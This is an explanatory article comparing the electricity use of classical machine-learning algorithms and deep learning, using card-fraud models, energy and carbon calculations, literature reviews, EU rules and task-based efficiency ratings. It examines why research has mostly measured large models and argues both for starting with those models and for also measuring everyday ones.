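# The energy use of classical machine learning and deep learning, and why mostly large models are measured

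## How learning algorithms work and use electricity

Machine learning fits computer programs to past examples so that they can make predictions about new cases. Deep learning does this with neural networks of several layers, from small ones up to the large language models behind chatbots. Classical algorithms such as logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour search do it without neural networks, and they still handle much routine prediction. All of these programs use electricity, but most published figures on the energy use of AI concern neural networks with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Far less is known about the energy use of small models, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

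Card fraud detection is a good task for comparing the methods. The Université Libre de Bruxelles released a table of 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Each row holds 30 numbers that a model can use: the time, the amount, and 28 others that the university anonymised. Popova and Gardi (2025), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, trained five kinds of model on three quarters of the table and tested them on the rest. Each model uses the 30 numbers to classify a payment as fraudulent or genuine.

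### How the algorithms learn and predict

Logistic regression multiplies each of the 30 numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₃₀x₃₀))

The x's describe the payment and the β's are the weights. Learning means searching for the weights that produce probabilities closest to the known outcomes, usually by starting from a guess and adjusting it many times. The finished model is just 31 numbers, and scoring a payment takes 30 multiplications and a little more arithmetic.

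A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount exceeds some threshold. To build one, the computer tries many ways of splitting the training payments on each of the 30 numbers and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups purest. A common measure of impurity for two classes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of fraud in a group. It is zero when the group is all fraud or all genuine, and highest when the group is half fraud. The computer then repeats the search inside each group. Building the tree therefore requires going through the data many times, but a prediction only follows one path from top to bottom. According to *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual of the widely used free software library scikit-learn, the computation needed for a prediction grows only with the logarithm of the number of training examples. A balanced tree grown on Popova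 and Gardi's 213,605 training payments would need about 18 questions to classify a payment.

A single tree is often too weak, so practitioners combine many. A random forest trains its trees independently, each on a random resample of the data, and averages their answers. Gradient boosting trains trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost is a popular version, and its *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains that optimising all the trees at once is infeasible, so the software keeps the existing trees fixed and adds one at a time. The prediction after t trees is the prediction after t − 1 trees plus the output of the newest tree. To score a payment, the computer runs it through every tree and sums the results. A model of 100 trees, each six questions deep, requires at most 600 questions per payment.

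Nearest-neighbour search barely learns. It stores the training payments, and when a new payment arrives, it finds the most similar stored ones (Popova and Gardi used five) and assigns the most common label among them. Nearly all the computation happens during prediction. In the simplest version, the computer measures the distance from the new payment to each of the 213,605 stored ones. An index built in advance can skip most of those comparisons, but scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors* says that such indexes help less as the number of columns grows. The library's automatic setting compares the new payment with every stored one when there are more than 15 columns, and the fraud table has 30.

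A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, much as logistic regression does, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Popova and Gardi's network had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, with about 1,500 weights in total. In training, the computer sends a batch of payments forward through the network, compares the outputs with the correct answers, then works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts them all. Popova and Gardi's network went through the training data 15 times. Prediction needs only the forward pass. A large language model uses the same kind of arithmetic, but it has billions of weights and repeats the forward pass for each fragment of text it produces.

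On the untouched test data, the random forest detected 78.9% of the frauds, XGBoost and nearest neighbours 76.4% each, the neural network 65.8% and logistic regression 63.4%. The test set held only 123 frauds, so the random forest detected just three more than XGBoost, and a different split of the data might well reverse their order. But all five are workable candidates for the same job, so whoever builds the system could consider how much electricity each one uses when choosing between them.

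### Training, tuning and inference

*Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, a chapter of the Fraud Detection Handbook, a free textbook from the same Brussels university, divides building a fraud detection system into two stages. Training fits a model to payments whose outcome is already known. Inference, or prediction, applies the fitted model to new payments. A card network may process millions of payments a day, and each prediction may have to come within tens of milliseconds. Training is also repeated, because a model slowly goes out of date as customers change their habits and fraudsters change their methods.

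Tuning comes between the two stages. Every algorithm has settings that training does not learn, such as how many questions deep a tree may go, and a poor choice can ruin the model. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* trained trees of different depths on real card payments and scored how well each tree ranked frauds above genuine payments, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A tree with a depth limit of 50 scored 1.000 on the payments it had learned from but 0.545 on new ones, because it had memorised the training data. A tree with a limit of eight scored 0.838 on new payments.

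The only way to find such a setting is to try several, and each try is a full training run. For random forests, the researchers tried 12 combinations of tree depth and number of trees. For XGBoost they tried 18, because they also varied how strongly each new tree corrects the last. They repeated every combination on several stretches of the data to check that a good score was not luck. The search took 695 seconds for logistic regression, 1,617 for decision trees, 3,616 for random forests and 8,789 (almost two and a half hours) for XGBoost. The Fraud Detection Handbook's chapter *Summary* notes that this computing time can become a bottleneck for models that need regular updates. A figure for "the energy of training" can thus cover one fit or a search of dozens of fits, and the two may differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

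### From power to energy

Those times are not yet energy. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and energy is average power multiplied by time:

E = P × t

One watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour is one watt sustained for an hour, or 3,600 joules, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills, is 1,000 watt-hours. If the server drew 300 watts, a round figure assumed here, during the 8,789-second XGBoost search, it used 8,789 × 300, or about 2.64 million joules. Dividing by 3,600 gives 732 watt-hours, or 0.73 kWh.

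The decision-tree search shows why running time is a poor substitute for measuring power. It took a little under a fifth as long as XGBoost. But the server had 40 processor cores, and the researchers spread the work over many cores only for XGBoost and the random forests. A server with one busy core draws much less power than a server with 40 busy cores. If it drew 120 watts (again a round figure), the tree search would have used 54 watt-hours, about a fourteenth of the XGBoost total. The ratio between the two in energy would then be more than twice the ratio in time.

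A computer's processor contains billions of transistors, and each time one switches on or off, it turns a little electricity into heat. Graphics chips and other accelerators also work this way, but they carry out thousands of multiplications at once, which suits neural networks. A single accelerator can draw several hundred watts. Memory needs power to hold data and to move it to and from the processor. An idle server still uses electricity for its memory, fans and power supply. Nearly all of the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and in a data centre the cooling equipment that removes this heat uses more electricity.

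In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Google researchers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that serve the company's Gemini assistant and estimated that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The accelerators used 58% of that energy, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 25%, idle machines reserved for surges in traffic 10%, and cooling and other overhead 8%. To account for the overhead, the researchers multiplied the machines' energy use by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy use of the whole building divided by that of its computing equipment. Google's average PUE is 1.09. In a building with that PUE, the XGBoost search above would account for 0.80 kWh with overhead included, instead of 0.73 kWh.

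Energy estimates vary considerably with what the analyst counts. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the active accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, as a laboratory benchmark in effect does, the same prompt used 0.10 watt-hours, less than half the full figure. The shares come from one company's large model and will not apply to a fraud model on an ordinary server, which may have no accelerator. Idle time could easily account for a larger share there, because a machine that must answer within milliseconds has to stay on between payments.

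### From energy to carbon, water and hardware

To convert electricity into greenhouse gas emissions, an analyst multiplies it by the carbon intensity of the grid that supplied it:

emissions (g CO2e) = E (kWh) × grid intensity (g CO2e per kWh)

The unit CO2e, "carbon dioxide equivalent", puts methane and other gases on the same scale as carbon dioxide. Grid intensity depends on how a region generates its electricity. Worldwide, fossil fuels supplied 57% of electricity in 2025, and coal alone supplied 33%, according to the research group Ember's *World* (2026). In France, more than 95% of electricity came from low-carbon sources, and the consultancy Enerdata, citing the French grid operator, gives an intensity below 20 grams. For other regions, the table below applies the 2025 figures from the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) to the XGBoost search, which used 0.73 kWh.

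| Grid | Intensity in 2025 (g per kWh) | Emissions of a 0.73 kWh run (g) |
|---|---|---|
| France | under 20 | under 15 |
| European Union | 170 | 124 |
| World average | 435 | 318 |
| China | 530 | 387 |
| Southeast Asia | 640 | 467 |
| India | 695 | 507 |

Running the same code on the same machine causes over thirty times more emissions in India than in France. Two studies that report only carbon can therefore disagree about an algorithm just because they ran it in different places, so energy is the safer measure for comparing algorithms. Figures for carbon intensity, the emissions per kWh of electricity, also differ in what they count. The IEA counts only carbon dioxide, whereas Ember includes other greenhouse gases and arrives at a world average of 458 grams per kWh, as reported in Down To Earth's *Clean energy meets entire global demand growth as renewables overtake coal*. The difference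 is much larger when a company counts the clean power it buys. Elsworth and colleagues put Google's 2024 intensity at 345 grams per kWh on the grids where its data centres are, and 94 grams after subtracting the company's purchases of carbon-free energy. They used the lower figure to calculate emissions per prompt.

Electricity is only part of the footprint. Making chips and servers takes energy and materials, and analysts usually spread the resulting "embodied" emissions over the hours that the machines work. Google attributes 0.010 grams of CO2e per prompt to hardware and the company's direct emissions, and 0.023 grams to electricity, so hardware and direct emissions make up about 30% of the total. This share depends heavily on the emissions figure used for the grid. At 345 grams per kWh, the electricity behind a prompt would cause about 0.083 grams, and the share would fall to roughly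 a tenth. Data centres also evaporate water to carry off heat. Google's use 1.15 litres per kWh of computing, or 0.26 millilitres for the median prompt.

In *Green AI*, Rojahn and Grum (2025) reviewed 103 studies from the field of the same name, in which researchers report and try to reduce the computing resources a model uses, alongside measuring its accuracy. They found that water and the supply chain still get little attention, and that cloud providers' reporting tools often leave both out. Most available comparisons of classical algorithms and deep learning cover only electricity. They probably understate the relative impact of deep learning where it needs specialised chips that a classical algorithm doesn't, though it is hard to say by how much. A small model often runs on a computer that its owner would have bought anyway, and there is no agreed way to decide how much of the impact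 of manufacturing that computer to attribute to the model.

### Energy per run, per lifetime and in total

Even when only electricity is counted, a model's "energy use" can mean three different things. One is energy per run, the electricity used by one training run or one prediction. It is the easiest of the three to measure, and most experiments report it.

Energy over a model's life adds up all the runs:

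E(life) = E(fitting) × number of fittings + E(prediction) × number of predictions

If a bank repeated the XGBoost search every week, the searches would use 38 kWh a year. If it also scored a million payments a day at one joule each (an assumed figure, like the wattages above), the scoring would use 101 kWh a year. Scoring one payment uses less than two millionths of the energy of one search, but at this volume scoring uses more than twice as much energy over the year. With ten thousand payments a day, the searches would use more.

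The total energy use of machine learning is the sum of the lifetime energy use of every model in use, whether in a bank, a shop or a data centre. This total depends on how many models there are and how much people use them, and an experiment on a single machine cannot measure either. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year. Whether Gemini's total energy use also fell depends on how many more prompts people sent.

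## Why large models are measured, and the case for starting with them

Much of the research on AI's energy use traces back to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated how much electricity it took to train several neural networks that process text. The researchers ran each network for up to a day and sampled how much power the graphics chips, main processor and memory drew. They multiplied the average power by the training time its developers had reported, and then by a PUE of 1.58 to cover cooling and other overhead. The table gives four of their estimates. The Transformer is the network design behind today's large language models, and BERT is an early language model that uses it.

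| Work done | Energy with overhead (kWh) | Emissions (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base Transformer (65 million parameters) | 27 | 12 |
| Training the big Transformer (213 million parameters) | 201 | 87 |
| Training BERT (110 million parameters) | 1,507 | 652 |
| Architecture search for a better Transformer | 656,347 | 284,000 |

The last row later caused a lot of confusion. An architecture search trains and compares many candidate networks to find a better design. Google researchers ran one such search for 979 million training steps. Training the big Transformer once takes 300,000 steps, so Strubell and colleagues in effect counted the search as about 3,260 full trainings. The resulting emissions are about five times those of an average car over its lifetime, including fuel.

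Strubell and colleagues also examined the logs of one of their own language models. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over about six months, enough to keep 60 graphics chips busy the whole time. A single training run of the finished model caused about 18 kg of emissions, while the whole project caused about 35,600 kg, some 2,000 times as much. They therefore asked researchers to report how long a model takes to train and how sensitive it is to its settings, information that would be just as useful for a decision tree.

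Schwartz and colleagues soon gave the concern a name, "Green AI", according to *A Systematic Review of Green AI* (Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz, 2023). Its opposite, "Red AI", pursues better accuracy through massive computing power, without regard for the resources used. Schwartz and colleagues pointed to a 300,000-fold increase in the computing used to train leading deep learning models between 2012 and 2017, from the image classifier AlexNet to the game-playing program AlphaZero. That comparison covers only the systems that used the most computing in each period, so typical models may have grown far more slowly. Schwartz and colleagues also took a random sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that 75% to 90% aimed to improve accuracy, depending on the conference, while far fewer aimed to improve efficiency.

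Their account of what makes a result expensive fits in one line:

cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments run to choose the settings. The formula is simplified, but it applies to gradient-boosted trees about as well as to language models. Schwartz and colleagues used it to discuss neural networks because all three quantities were growing fastest there.

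### What researchers have studied

Verdecchia and colleagues searched the Green AI literature in July 2022 and found 98 papers, three quarters of them published since 2020. Of these, 49 dealt with training, 17 with inference and 32 with both. Only 51 papers focused on a specific kind of algorithm, 41 of them on neural networks and five on decision trees. Images were the most common kind of data, used in 42 papers, while only 10 papers used numeric data, such as a table of card payments. Verdecchia and colleagues suspect that researchers chose images mostly for convenience, because standard image collections and ready-made image models are easy to get.

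Researchers do measure classical models, though less often. One paper in the review compared the energy efficiency of common machine learning algorithms on clinical laboratory data. Another changed how decision trees choose their splits and cut energy use by up to 31% with little loss of accuracy. The review may also have missed some of this work, because its initial search required "green" or "sustainab-" in a paper's title, and a paper on the power draw of a random forest on a small sensor may use neither word. Following citations from the first 16 papers brought in the other 82, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

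Newer reviews suggest that the emphasis on neural networks has continued. *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (Garrab, Boughriou and Ben Sassi, 2026) searched for papers on "Green AI" and "Green Deep Learning", then ran an experiment on six deep networks. *The Green Software Landscape* (Hort, Kechagia and Sarro, 2026) collected 390 papers on software energy use from leading software engineering venues. Few of those published before 2020 were about AI, but by 2024 it was the leading subject, with 18 papers that year. The review put all machine learning in one category, from classical algorithms to language models, so its count shows how fast interest in AI grew but not which algorithms attracted that interest.

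Research seems to be shifting from training towards inference. According to *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), the literature has focused mainly on training, although inference accounts for an estimated 60% of AI's energy use. By November 2026 there was enough work on inference for a separate review, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), but it too is about large models. The share of papers on classical algorithms may have changed somewhat since 2022, but there is little sign of it in these reviews.

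### Why research settled on large models

Striking numbers are the best-documented cause of the focus on large models. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-authored, traces how the "five cars" figure spread. An author's tweet about the 2019 paper circulated widely, MIT Technology Review and Forbes picked the story up, and the emissions from a rare architecture search came to be presented as those from training "an AI model". The mistake also entered the research literature. As late as 2024, Clemm and Wimalawarne's *Towards Green AI* gave the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one large Transformer.

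By then the figure had been known to be wrong for three years, even for the search. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at Google, had access to the details of the original experiment. Their 2021 paper, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, reports that the search used 7.5 megawatt-hours (MWh, or 1,000 kWh each) and caused 3.2 tonnes of emissions, 88 times less than the estimate. Google's efficient chips and data centres explain part of the gap. Most of it arose because the researchers who ran the search had compared candidate designs on a small stand-in task and trained only the best ones at full size, which outsiders could not easily tell from the published paper. Even so, "five cars" is now too low for many large models. Luccioni and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 family caused 11,390 tonnes of emissions, about 40 times the "five cars" figure.

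Another well-known figure, 3 watt-hours per exchange with a language model, has an even weaker basis. In 2023 the chairman of Google's parent company said that such an exchange probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. An analyst then multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption and found that 53 repeated either the 3 watt-hours or the tenfold comparison.

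This shows that headline figures shaped news coverage, but their effect on researchers is harder to establish. Verdecchia and colleagues call the paper by Strubell and colleagues an "eye-opener" for the field, and they found 7 Green AI papers from 2019 and 20 from 2020. But language models were also growing quickly in those years and might have attracted researchers' attention even without the paper.

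Convenience is another documented cause, at least for the focus on training. Patterson and colleagues cite industry estimates that inference makes up 80% to 90% of machine learning work, yet they chose to study training because it is "more isolated and thus easier to investigate". A large training run has a start, an end and its own machines, so a short calculation gives its energy use. To train GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, 10,000 graphics chips ran for 14.8 days at an average of 330 watts each, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10:

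10,000 × 0.33 kW × 14.8 × 24 h × 1.10 ≈ 1,289,000 kWh

This is within a fraction of a percent of the 1,287 MWh that Patterson and colleagues report.

The energy use of a fraud model that shares an ordinary server with a database and a payment system is much harder to measure separately. We can reasonably infer that this discourages people from measuring small models, and Google's practice of training large models on dedicated machines fits that explanation. However, measuring a small model in isolation on a laptop is not difficult, and many researchers could do it if they thought the result mattered.

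The available measuring tools only partly explain why mostly large models are measured, since they also work on ordinary processors. Strubell and colleagues measured the power of graphics chips and, through an interface built into Intel's processors, of ordinary processors too. CarbonTracker, a program that monitors training runs, also covers both, and Garrab and colleagues ran their whole experiment on ordinary processors. Some published rankings, however, are biased towards models that run on graphics chips. The inference figures that Luccioni and colleagues list come from the AI Energy Score, a project that compares models' efficiency, and include only the energy used by graphics chips. A decision tree running on an ordinary processor could not be ranked on that measure because it uses no graphics chip.

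Company disclosures came too late to have started the trend. Google published its figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini prompt in 2025, three years after Verdecchia and colleagues found that most algorithm-specific papers concerned neural networks. Disclosures are also rare. Luccioni and colleagues checked 754 notable AI models released since 2010 and found that the share whose developers directly reported energy or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, 84% of usage in May 2025 went to models with no environmental information. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. Google's Gemini figure does not contradict this, because it covers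 answering prompts, not training. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the energy used by the final training run.

### What the law requires

European law also singles out large models. The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose AI models must keep. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, typically after training on a large amount of unlabelled data. *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm White & Case, gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama as examples. A single-task fraud detector trained on labelled payments falls outside the definition, even if many banks use it.

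The documentation must include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption", according to *obligations on gpai providers*, a guide by another law firm, Taylor Wessing. A provider that does not know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. That is a sensible fallback, but the architecture search case suggests such estimates can be far off.

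Everyday models may come under a less strict part of the Act. According to the SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, the European Commission must ask standards bodies for ways to reduce the energy that "high-risk" AI systems use over their lifetime. High-risk is the Act's category for sensitive uses such as hiring, and some of those systems could well run on classical algorithms. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has also consulted on how to measure energy use in both training and inference, and that the results may lead to an energy label for AI. Among the changes meant to simplify the Act, the Commission lists simpler technical documentation for small mid-cap companies, which reduces paperwork for some firms but adds no energy requirement for small models.

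The Act became law in 2024, so it cannot explain what researchers had chosen to measure by 2022. It could still reinforce the focus on large models, because it requires companies to produce energy figures for general-purpose models but not for a simple fraud-detection model.

### The case for starting with the largest models

It makes sense to measure large models first because measurement takes time and skill, and a single large model can use as much energy as a great many small ones. Luccioni and colleagues list 3,500 MWh for training Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The XGBoost search described earlier used about 0.73 kWh, assuming a power draw of 300 watts. By these figures, the training run used as much energy as about 4.8 million such searches, and cutting its energy use by 1% would offset about 48,000 of them.

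Energy use is also very uneven among large models. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) studied Hugging Face, the most widely used public library of AI models. Fewer than 0.2% of its models come with any environmental information, so the researchers estimated most of the emissions. For language models, they calculated the amount of arithmetic in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments used. They converted this into electricity using the efficiency of the chips, and then into emissions.

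Training the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads caused an estimated 60,000 tonnes of emissions, give or take 24,000. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B alone accounts for an estimated 8,176 tonnes, or about a seventh of the total, while a small image model called BioCLIP accounts for 0.2 tonnes. An accurate figure for Llama 3.1 405B would therefore improve the estimate of the total far more than accurate figures for a thousand models like BioCLIP.

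Wang and colleagues also report that models adapted from existing ones caused only about 7% of the emissions. But their averages imply that adapted models made up only about a tenth of the sample, so this is weaker evidence of concentration than it appears. More importantly, the sample covers popular language, image and sound models on Hugging Face, which leaves out private models such as a bank's fraud detector. The study shows that a few large models dominate the training emissions of published neural networks, but not how those emissions compare with the total for everyday models in private use.

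Growth is another reason to start with large models. In the same sample, annual training emissions rose roughly 90-fold, from about 450 tonnes in 2020–2021 to more than 40,000 in 2024–2025. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) argued that four practices could cut the energy of training by up to 100 times, and that total emissions would fall if the whole field adopted them. The practices may well have prevented even faster growth, but among popular open models, the growth in training has outweighed any gains in efficiency. Pressure on electricity supply is also growing, and the International Energy Agency expects data centres' demand to double between 2024 and 2030.

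The last argument for starting with large models is that their developers can act on the measurements. In their 2021 paper, Patterson and colleagues compared two ways of training a translation model to about the same accuracy. The first used the big Transformer on graphics chips in an average American data centre and took 316 kWh. The second used the improved design from the architecture search, on Google's own chips in Iowa, and took 30 kWh. Emissions from the second were lower by a factor of 57, after subtracting the clean power that Google had bought. Some of the researchers' colleagues moved a large training run to a cleaner data centre after reading a draft of the paper.

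A company that serves one model to millions of people can apply an energy-saving improvement to every prompt at once. Small models have thousands of separate owners, who would each have to measure and improve their own. Most of the largest companies publish so little that we can't say exactly how much of AI's energy use they control, which is another reason to press them for figures first.

### What a large model's figure leaves out

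The main objection to this case is that a large model's energy figure does not show whether the task needed a large model. Suppose a company reports that its language model uses 28 watt-hours to sort 1,000 customer reviews into positive and negative. An engineer could use that figure to look for a better chip or a shorter prompt. Switching to a much smaller model may save more energy, but the engineer could not tell from the figure whether one would do the job.

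Figures collected by Luccioni and colleagues show how much more energy large models can use than small ones. To sort text into categories, T5 11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, used 27.79 watt-hours of GPU energy per 1,000 queries. A small neural network for film reviews used 0.22 watt-hours, about 126 times less. To find the answer to a question in a passage, T5 11B used 178.13 watt-hours and the smallest model used 0.06, a ratio of nearly 3,000.

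These ratios do not prove that anyone should switch, because the list gives no accuracy figures and the smallest model may answer too many questions wrongly to be useful. The list also has no classical algorithms, so it cannot show whether logistic regression would have been good enough for the film reviews. A large model may also replace several small ones. Patterson and colleagues note that GPT-3 can take on a new task from a few examples, whereas smaller models need retraining for each task. Choosing between a large and a small model requires knowing how much energy each uses and how accurate each is on the same task, as well as how many tasks and predictions each will handle.

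## The case for measuring everyday models

The case for measuring small models dates from 2019, the same year as the "five cars" estimate. In *Energy Usage Reports*, Lottick, Susai and colleagues (2019) presented a free program that measures how much electricity a piece of code uses. They tried it on small neural networks and three classical algorithms. They had expected the models that used more energy to be more accurate, which would partly have justified the extra energy, but they found no such simple pattern. They concluded that developers should consider energy use when they choose a model, especially one they will retrain often.

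People who argue for measuring everyday models tend to mix three arguments. The first is that small models use a lot of energy in total because there are so many of them and they run constantly. The second is that nobody can tell how much energy a large model wastes without knowing how much a small model would use to do the same job. The third is that ordinary developers can change their own algorithm, data and code, but not a frontier model (one of the most capable models, from companies such as OpenAI or Google). Each argument needs different evidence, and any of them could hold if the others failed.

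### Many small models may add up

Training a small model once takes very little energy. Verdecchia, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Green AI*, trained six classical algorithms to detect spam among 5,574 text messages. The random forest used the most energy, at only 1.98 joules per run. But total energy use also depends on how many models there are and how often they run, and people who argue for measuring everyday models because of their number point to those two factors.

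Verdecchia and colleagues cite the 2,000-fold gap that Strubell and colleagues found between one training run and a whole project. Making predictions can require many more runs. In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) estimate that Google Translate handles about a billion queries a day. They also calculate that BLOOMz-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, would use as much energy making about 590 million predictions as it did in training. At Google Translate's rate, it would make that many predictions in about 14 hours.

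Google Translate is one very large service, though, so it is weak evidence about everyday models. Multiplying the spam filter's training energy by 2,000 to cover development would give about 1.1 watt-hours, less than the energy of five median Gemini prompts. Even that is probably too high, because few people would spend six months and run thousands of training jobs to develop a spam filter. None of these researchers counts how many small models are in use or how often they run, so the argument that small models matter because there are so many of them is still a conjecture.

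A bank or retailer could test the case for measuring everyday models by listing its models, counting each one's daily predictions and metering the machines that run them, including idle time. The case would be much stronger if such inventories, scaled up, accounted for a noticeable share of AI's electricity use, and it would fail if even a generous estimate came to a tiny fraction. The total may also rise as models become more efficient. Verdecchia and colleagues describe this rebound effect, in which developers use efficiency gains to put AI into devices, such as phones, that could not run it before.

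### A large model needs a baseline

Substitution is a reason to measure small models even if they use almost no energy in total. Luccioni and colleagues (2023) describe companies replacing smaller models such as BERT with general-purpose language models in web search, email and navigation. They see no convincing evidence that such well-defined tasks need the larger models.

*An Energy-Based Comparative Analysis of Common Approaches to Text Classification* (Gultekin, Globo and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 2019 study by Strubell and colleagues did not compare energy use with accuracy. The 2019 study also covered only neural networks, leaving out light methods such as support vector machines (a classical algorithm that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes). In tests on legal texts, Gultekin and colleagues found that light methods often performed almost as well as language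 models while using far less energy. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) draws a similar lesson from work by Varoquaux and colleagues, and recommends comparing every large model with simpler baselines.

If a small model can take over N predictions from a large one, the saving is:

saving = N × (E(large) − E(small))

Microsoft Research's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* puts the median query to a well-optimised frontier-scale model at 0.31 watt-hours. A prediction from gradient-boosted trees takes less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours, according to a figure that Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) cite in *AgentStop*. If trees could handle the same task, moving a million queries to them would save about 310 kWh, and whether they used 0.01 or 0.001 milliwatt-hours per prediction would make no practical difference. A rough energy figure for the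 small model is therefore enough, but the comparison also requires a reliable accuracy figure on the same task, which is harder to get.

A large model's energy use can also be much higher than the median. Fortune (2025) reported that in tests of 40 open models, those that reason at length before answering used 30 times more power on average than those without that ability or with it switched off.

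Evidence that a small model can match a large one on a task companies now give to the large one would support this argument. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) comes close to showing this. It reports that small language models adapted to the job matched or beat frontier models at relation extraction, which means finding how the people and things named in a text are connected. All of these models are neural networks, so the result supports using smaller models but not necessarily classical ones. The argument would be weaker if small models made serious mistakes on such tasks, or if companies mostly used large models for new work that no small model could do.

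### Comparing models by task

One way to get the missing figures is to measure the energy use of every model that can do a single job. This proposal is separate from the three arguments, and it would be useful even to someone who doubts that small models use much energy in total. It doesn't assume that the small model will use the least energy.

The 2023 study by Luccioni and colleagues is the best-known attempt. They measured 80 popular task-specific models across ten tasks, and eight multi-purpose models on three of those tasks. They ran each model on 1,000 queries from each of three datasets, one query at a time, and repeated every test ten times. The table gives average energy use for some of the task-specific models.

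| Task | Energy per 1,000 queries (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Sorting text into categories | 2 |
| Sorting images into categories | 7 |
| Generating text | 47 |
| Summarising text | 49 |
| Captioning images | 63 |
| Generating images | 2,907 |

Task type explained more of the variation than model size. Within a task, the multi-purpose models used more energy than the specialized ones. BLOOMz-7B caused about 15 times the emissions of a BERT model built to classify text as positive or negative. All the tests ran in one region, so the energy ratio should be about the same. Size explains only part of the gap, because a specialized model picks between a few labels, whereas a generative model chooses each word of its answer from its whole vocabulary.

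However, the multi-purpose models were more accurate on average at classifying text, and the specialists varied widely, so the model that used less energy was not always as good. The energy figures also include the idle power of seven other graphics chips in the same machine, which raises every figure and probably narrows the gaps between models. A busy service would use less energy per query because it handles many queries at once.

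The AI Energy Score turned this kind of study into an ongoing rating. It keeps eight of the ten tasks and adds speech recognition and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* lists 166 models at launch, each rated from one to five stars. Guessing a model's energy use from its size is risky. On the leaderboard, SmolLM3-3B, with 3 billion parameters, used 12,791 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, more than the 9,462 used by Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which has 14 billion.

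Neither project includes a classical algorithm. Luccioni and colleagues took their models from Hugging Face and ran them with its Transformers library, which is for neural networks. The AI Energy Score accepts only models that work with Transformers or with Diffusers, a similar library for generating images. Its planned extensions cover reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and other kinds of neural network. No task in either project involves making predictions from a table of data.

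This is probably because both projects chose tasks by their popularity on Hugging Face, as did *Small is Sufficient* (2025), a study of how much energy smaller models could save worldwide. A bank's fraud model doesn't appear in the site's download counts. The omission matters because the star ratings are relative. A five-star model for sorting film reviews is efficient compared with the other neural networks on the list, but it may still use far more energy than logistic regression. This looks easy to fix, at least for text. The AI Energy Score already records the energy used by the CPU and memory, so if its score included that energy, logistic regression could be rated on the same 1,000 texts.

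### A small model inside a large system

A small model can sometimes be used alongside a large one rather than instead of it. AgentStop, a program built by Pham and colleagues, uses a classical algorithm to cut the energy use of a language model working as an agent. An agent carries out a task in many steps and calls tools such as web search. When the researchers ran such agents on a laptop, a failed coding run used 3.0 watt-hours on average, twice as much as a successful one.

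AgentStop uses gradient-boosted trees to predict, after a given step, whether an agent's run will fail. The trees' inputs are how much text the agent has produced, how much each step repeats the one before, and the probabilities the language model assigned to its least likely word choices. If the predicted chance of failure is high enough, AgentStop ends the run.

Pham and colleagues summarise the result as a 15–20% cut in wasted energy, with less than 5% of the successful runs lost. They count the energy of all failed runs as wasted, including runs that would have succeeded if AgentStop had not ended them. By task, the cut was 18–19% on coding, more than 20% on questions that require several documents, and 25% on simpler questions. One prediction from the trees uses about 1/300,000 of the energy of a failed coding run.

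These savings are simulated. The researchers recorded complete runs and calculated what stopping early would have saved. With a smaller language model of 1.7 billion parameters, AgentStop did no better than simpler stopping rules, because the trees could not separate the model's failed runs from its successful ones. The coding agent also failed on 81% of its tasks, which left more waste to cut than a better agent would.

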